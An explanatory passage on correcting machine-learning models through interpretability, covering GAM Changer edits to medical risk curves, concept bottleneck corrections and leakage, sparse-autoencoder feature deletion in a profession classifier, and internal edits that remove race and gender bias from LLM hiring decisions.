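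Whether the asthma term is a mistake depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the unedited model is a good one for a health insurer, which presumably wants to forecast deaths under the care patients usually get. It needs correcting only if a hospital will use it to choose treatment. The graph shows an expert which term to question, but she has to know from other sources how doctors treat asthma patients.

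Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. Caruana and colleagues built a second model for hospital readmissions that has more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting terms by importance when there are too many to examine carefully. A harmful term that affects only a small group of patients could then rank low.

### Editing a curve with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets people without programming skills edit an additive model. The user sees one curve at a time and selects part of it. She can flatten that part, drag it up or down, replace it with a straight line, force it to rise or fall steadily, or delete its effect. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, for everyone or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists the characteristics that are unusually common among the people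 affected. It saves every edit with the time and a note of the reason, and the user can undo any of them.

Wang and colleagues used it on the pneumonia model with a physician. The predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger. The drop could be due to chance because there were few patients that old, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. Without good evidence of lower risk, the physician did not want to deprive very old patients of care, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, because the edited model wrongly predicted the deaths of two patients who had survived. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, a disproportionate number of them women. The team also removed the effect of asthma.

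Another physician edited a model that predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk fell at very low blood pressure, where readings are often measurement errors. The physician raised the predicted risk there anyway, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so a similar curve might need the opposite edit. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for use in a large hospital but reported no results from patients. The evidence shows that doctors can make such edits, but it does not yet show that the edits improve care.

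### Correcting a concept inside a network

An X-ray has no columns such as age or asthma, so an additive model has no meaningful curves to show. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the network into two stages:

predicted outcome = f(g(x))

The first stage, g, turns the image x into concepts that people have named in advance. The second stage, f, predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. For knee X-rays, the outcome was arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts included bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

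To see how a correction works, take a simplified second stage with only two concepts, each scored from 0 to 3:

severity = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

The first stage scores a knee 1 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so the predicted severity is 2. A radiologist sees on the image that the supposed spur is an artefact. She changes the 3 to 0, and the predicted severity falls to 0.5. She doesn't need to know how the network turned pixels into a spur score.

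In Koh and colleagues' tests, correcting just two concepts reduced the typical severity error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Before any corrections, their models were about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading the knees. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best of their models misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. No radiologist took part in the correction tests. The researchers replaced the concepts their models predicted with the values recorded in the dataset, so the results assume that people correct concepts without making mistakes. Developers also need training images with every concept already labelled.

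A correct change can still make the prediction worse. Suppose the radiologist was right about the spur but missed that the narrowing was 3 instead of 1, so the true severity is 1.5. The original prediction of 2 was only 0.5 too high because its two errors partly cancelled out. With only the spur corrected, the prediction is 1.0 too low.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

An incomplete list of concepts causes another problem. A knee might have narrowing of 1, no spurs, and another sign of arthritis that isn't on the list. Its true severity is 1, but the formula gives only 0.5. If developers train both stages together and reward accurate predictions of severity, the network can learn to output 1 for spurs on such knees, which raises the predicted severity to 1. The "spurs" number then also contains information about the missing sign, which researchers call leakage. If a radiologist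 sees no spurs and corrects the 1 to 0, the predicted severity wrongly falls back to 0.5.

Koh and colleagues saw a similar failure in a network that they had trained with little emphasis on getting the concepts right. Correcting its concepts slightly increased its error. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉ is the network's value for a concept, C is the true value, and Y is the outcome. In other words, the network's "spurs" score reveals more about severity than real spurs do.

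Accurate concepts don't rule out leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) tests for it by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the network's concepts. If the second predicts the outcome better, the network's concepts contain extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a case where uninformative concepts still gave high accuracy, because the second stage received probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

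Developers can restrict a model to passing on only yes-or-no answers, which leaves less room for hidden information. But *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that such models started out much less accurate than the paper's own models and improved slowly when a person corrected only a few concepts. The paper's method instead penalises extra information during training, and the accuracy of its models rose with each group of concepts corrected.

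Researchers disagree about whether leakage has to be removed. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that it need not prevent useful corrections. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, which studies networks with a separate channel for whatever the concepts leave out. Earlier work proposed two conditions for harmless leakage: the channel must hold all the missing information, and information about each listed concept must stay with that concept. Verghese and colleagues prove that correcting a concept can still increase the error by any amount, even when the first condition holds almost exactly and the second holds exactly.

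The proof concerns specially constructed cases, but in their experiments harm was also greater when the list of concepts was less complete. Training a network to do well when someone corrects every concept did not reliably prevent harm when someone corrected only some. This matters because a reviewer will check only a few of the hundreds of concepts a model may have. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a training penalty whenever one more correction increases the average error. The penalty substantially reduced the harm without making the predictions less accurate.

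These corrections each change only one case, so they are closer to overrides than to edits of the model. Verghese and colleagues cite work on networks that learn to reapply earlier corrections, which would make the corrections more like edits. Such a network could also repeat a radiologist's mistake with other patients.

### Deleting features from a profession classifier

Researchers don't have to name the concepts in advance if they can find parts that people can interpret in an existing network. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried this with a small language model that classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. They trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could classify them correctly by detecting gender.

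They first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the language model's internal numbers as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and selected the 67 with the most influence. To judge what a feature represented, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They deleted the 55 features they decided had nothing to do with profession, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

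The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender accuracy" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
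| 55 features deleted by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then more training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| New classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This is the clearest case in which understanding the model's parts made a correction possible. Gender and profession matched perfectly in the original data, so the classifier could not have learned which one to use by retraining on those data alone. A person could tell the two apart by reading the features. When Marks and colleagues tried to read individual neurons instead, they could interpret almost none and gave up.

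The test was favourable to the method in some ways. The researchers judged the features themselves and knew that gender was the problem, although the method doesn't require this. Few people would dispute that gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A feature for gaps in employment would be much harder to judge in a hiring model, because the gaps might reflect reliability, illness or time spent raising children. The autoencoder also missed between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, and nobody can inspect that part.

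### Neutralising race and gender in hiring

Karvonen and Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited large language models that decided whether to interview job applicants. They first told the models not to discriminate, which worked when the prompt contained little else but often failed when they added details of a real company. With those details, the difference in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates between Black and White applicants with the same résumés rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Wherever such biases appeared, they favoured Black and female applicants.

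To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks averaged the model's internal numbers over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that represents race in the model. They did the same for gender. For each new applicant, they replaced the internal numbers v with

v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far the applicant lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the midpoint is 2 and an applicant is at 5, the edit subtracts 3. Every applicant ends up at 2, so later steps can't use this direction to tell them apart.

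After the edit, the differences in interview rates were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when only a college suggested the applicant's race, as with Morehouse College, where most students are Black. Deleting names from résumés would have left that clue in place. The edit caused a small loss of general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

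This correction required much less human understanding than the profession classifier did, because nobody had to read the features one by one. The researchers calculated it from the models' internal numbers and a set of examples labelled by race and gender. They could edit only open models, so they could not correct GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed racial differences of 6 to 9 points in one of the tests.

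An employer should also check what its recruiters do with the edited recommendations. Gillis and colleagues showed that removing group information can increase disparity when the person making the final decision has a mistaken belief about the groups.

### When the editor is prejudiced

If a bank divides 10,000 applications a year equally among 20 reviewers, a prejudiced reviewer affects 500 of them, but a prejudiced person who edits the model affects all 10,000. One of seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model worried that anyone behind the model could "just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accept that their safeguards can't guarantee that nobody will introduce harmful bias.

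Even well-meaning editors disagreed about whether to change the loan model, which gave people with almost no debt a lower score than people with a little. Five of the seven data scientists thought this made sense, since people who have never borrowed may be less reliable at repaying. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought the bank should not punish people for having no debt. Another data scientist refused to raise it without asking a finance expert. When reviewers override single decisions, such disagreements make an applicant's result depend on who reviews the file, whereas an edit to the model applies one person's opinion to every applicant.

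An edit is much easier to check, however. The bank can run the old and new versions on last year's 10,000 applications and see which decisions change, and for which groups, before any applicant is affected. It can count overrides only after they happen, and a single reviewer's record may be too short to show a pattern. If her 500 files were split evenly between two groups, each with a true refusal rate of 30%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 8 percentage points between their observed refusal rates.

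Overall accuracy is a poor test of an edit. Raising the predicted risk for patients over 100 changed accuracy by only 0.0004, and an edit that harmed an equally small group would be just as hard to notice. Accuracy can also fall after a good edit. If the test data come from the same hospitals, the asthma patients in them also went to intensive care and survived, so removing the asthma effect will tend to lower the model's measured accuracy. Counting changed decisions by group avoids both problems, but someone still has to judge whether the changes are justified.

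### Corrections that need no interpretation

Organisations can also correct a model that is not interpretable. Caruana and colleagues list three ways to repair a neural network that rates asthma patients as low risk: retrain it without those patients, remove asthma from the inputs, or change the recorded outcomes to reflect the care the patients received. All three need the same medical knowledge as editing the curve.

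Removing an input can be less reliable than editing its curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that when developers remove an input and retrain the model, the effects of related inputs change. Without asthma, the model might attribute some of the lower risk to wheezing. If an expert instead sets the asthma term to zero after training, the wheezing term stays unchanged, and the expert can see whether it also needs an edit.

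For the profession classifier, balanced data did slightly better than human judgment, with the worst group reaching 91.9% with balanced data and 89.0% with deleted features and further training. A developer who can collect balanced data may not need to interpret the model. Reading the features is more valuable when the data are unavailable or when nobody yet knows which group to balance. For the hiring models, the simplest correction that needed no interpretation was an instruction not to discriminate, which did much worse than the internal edit.

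A bank could instead set a different threshold for each group, which requires only scores, outcomes and group membership. Suppose that, among people who would repay, it refuses 20% in group B and 10% in group A. It could lower group B's threshold from 120 until the two rates matched, say at 110. This works equally well for a three-line score and a neural network. However, treating applicants differently by group may be illegal.

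But a threshold can't separate people the model scores wrongly from others in the same group. If group B's higher rate is due to missing card limits, the applicant who scored 90 would still be refused at a threshold of 110, even though her correct score is 144. Others in group B would benefit although their scores were right, and people in group A with missing limits would get no help. The bank could instead give everyone with an unreported limit 50 points for card use, which would raise her score to 130.

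The bank could make a similar correction to the data it feeds into an opaque model, but it would first have to discover that missing limits were the problem. Someone reading the third line of the score might ask what happens when the limit is missing. With an opaque model, an analyst could find the same fault by comparing borrowers with and without a reported limit and noticing that those without one repaid more often than their scores predicted.
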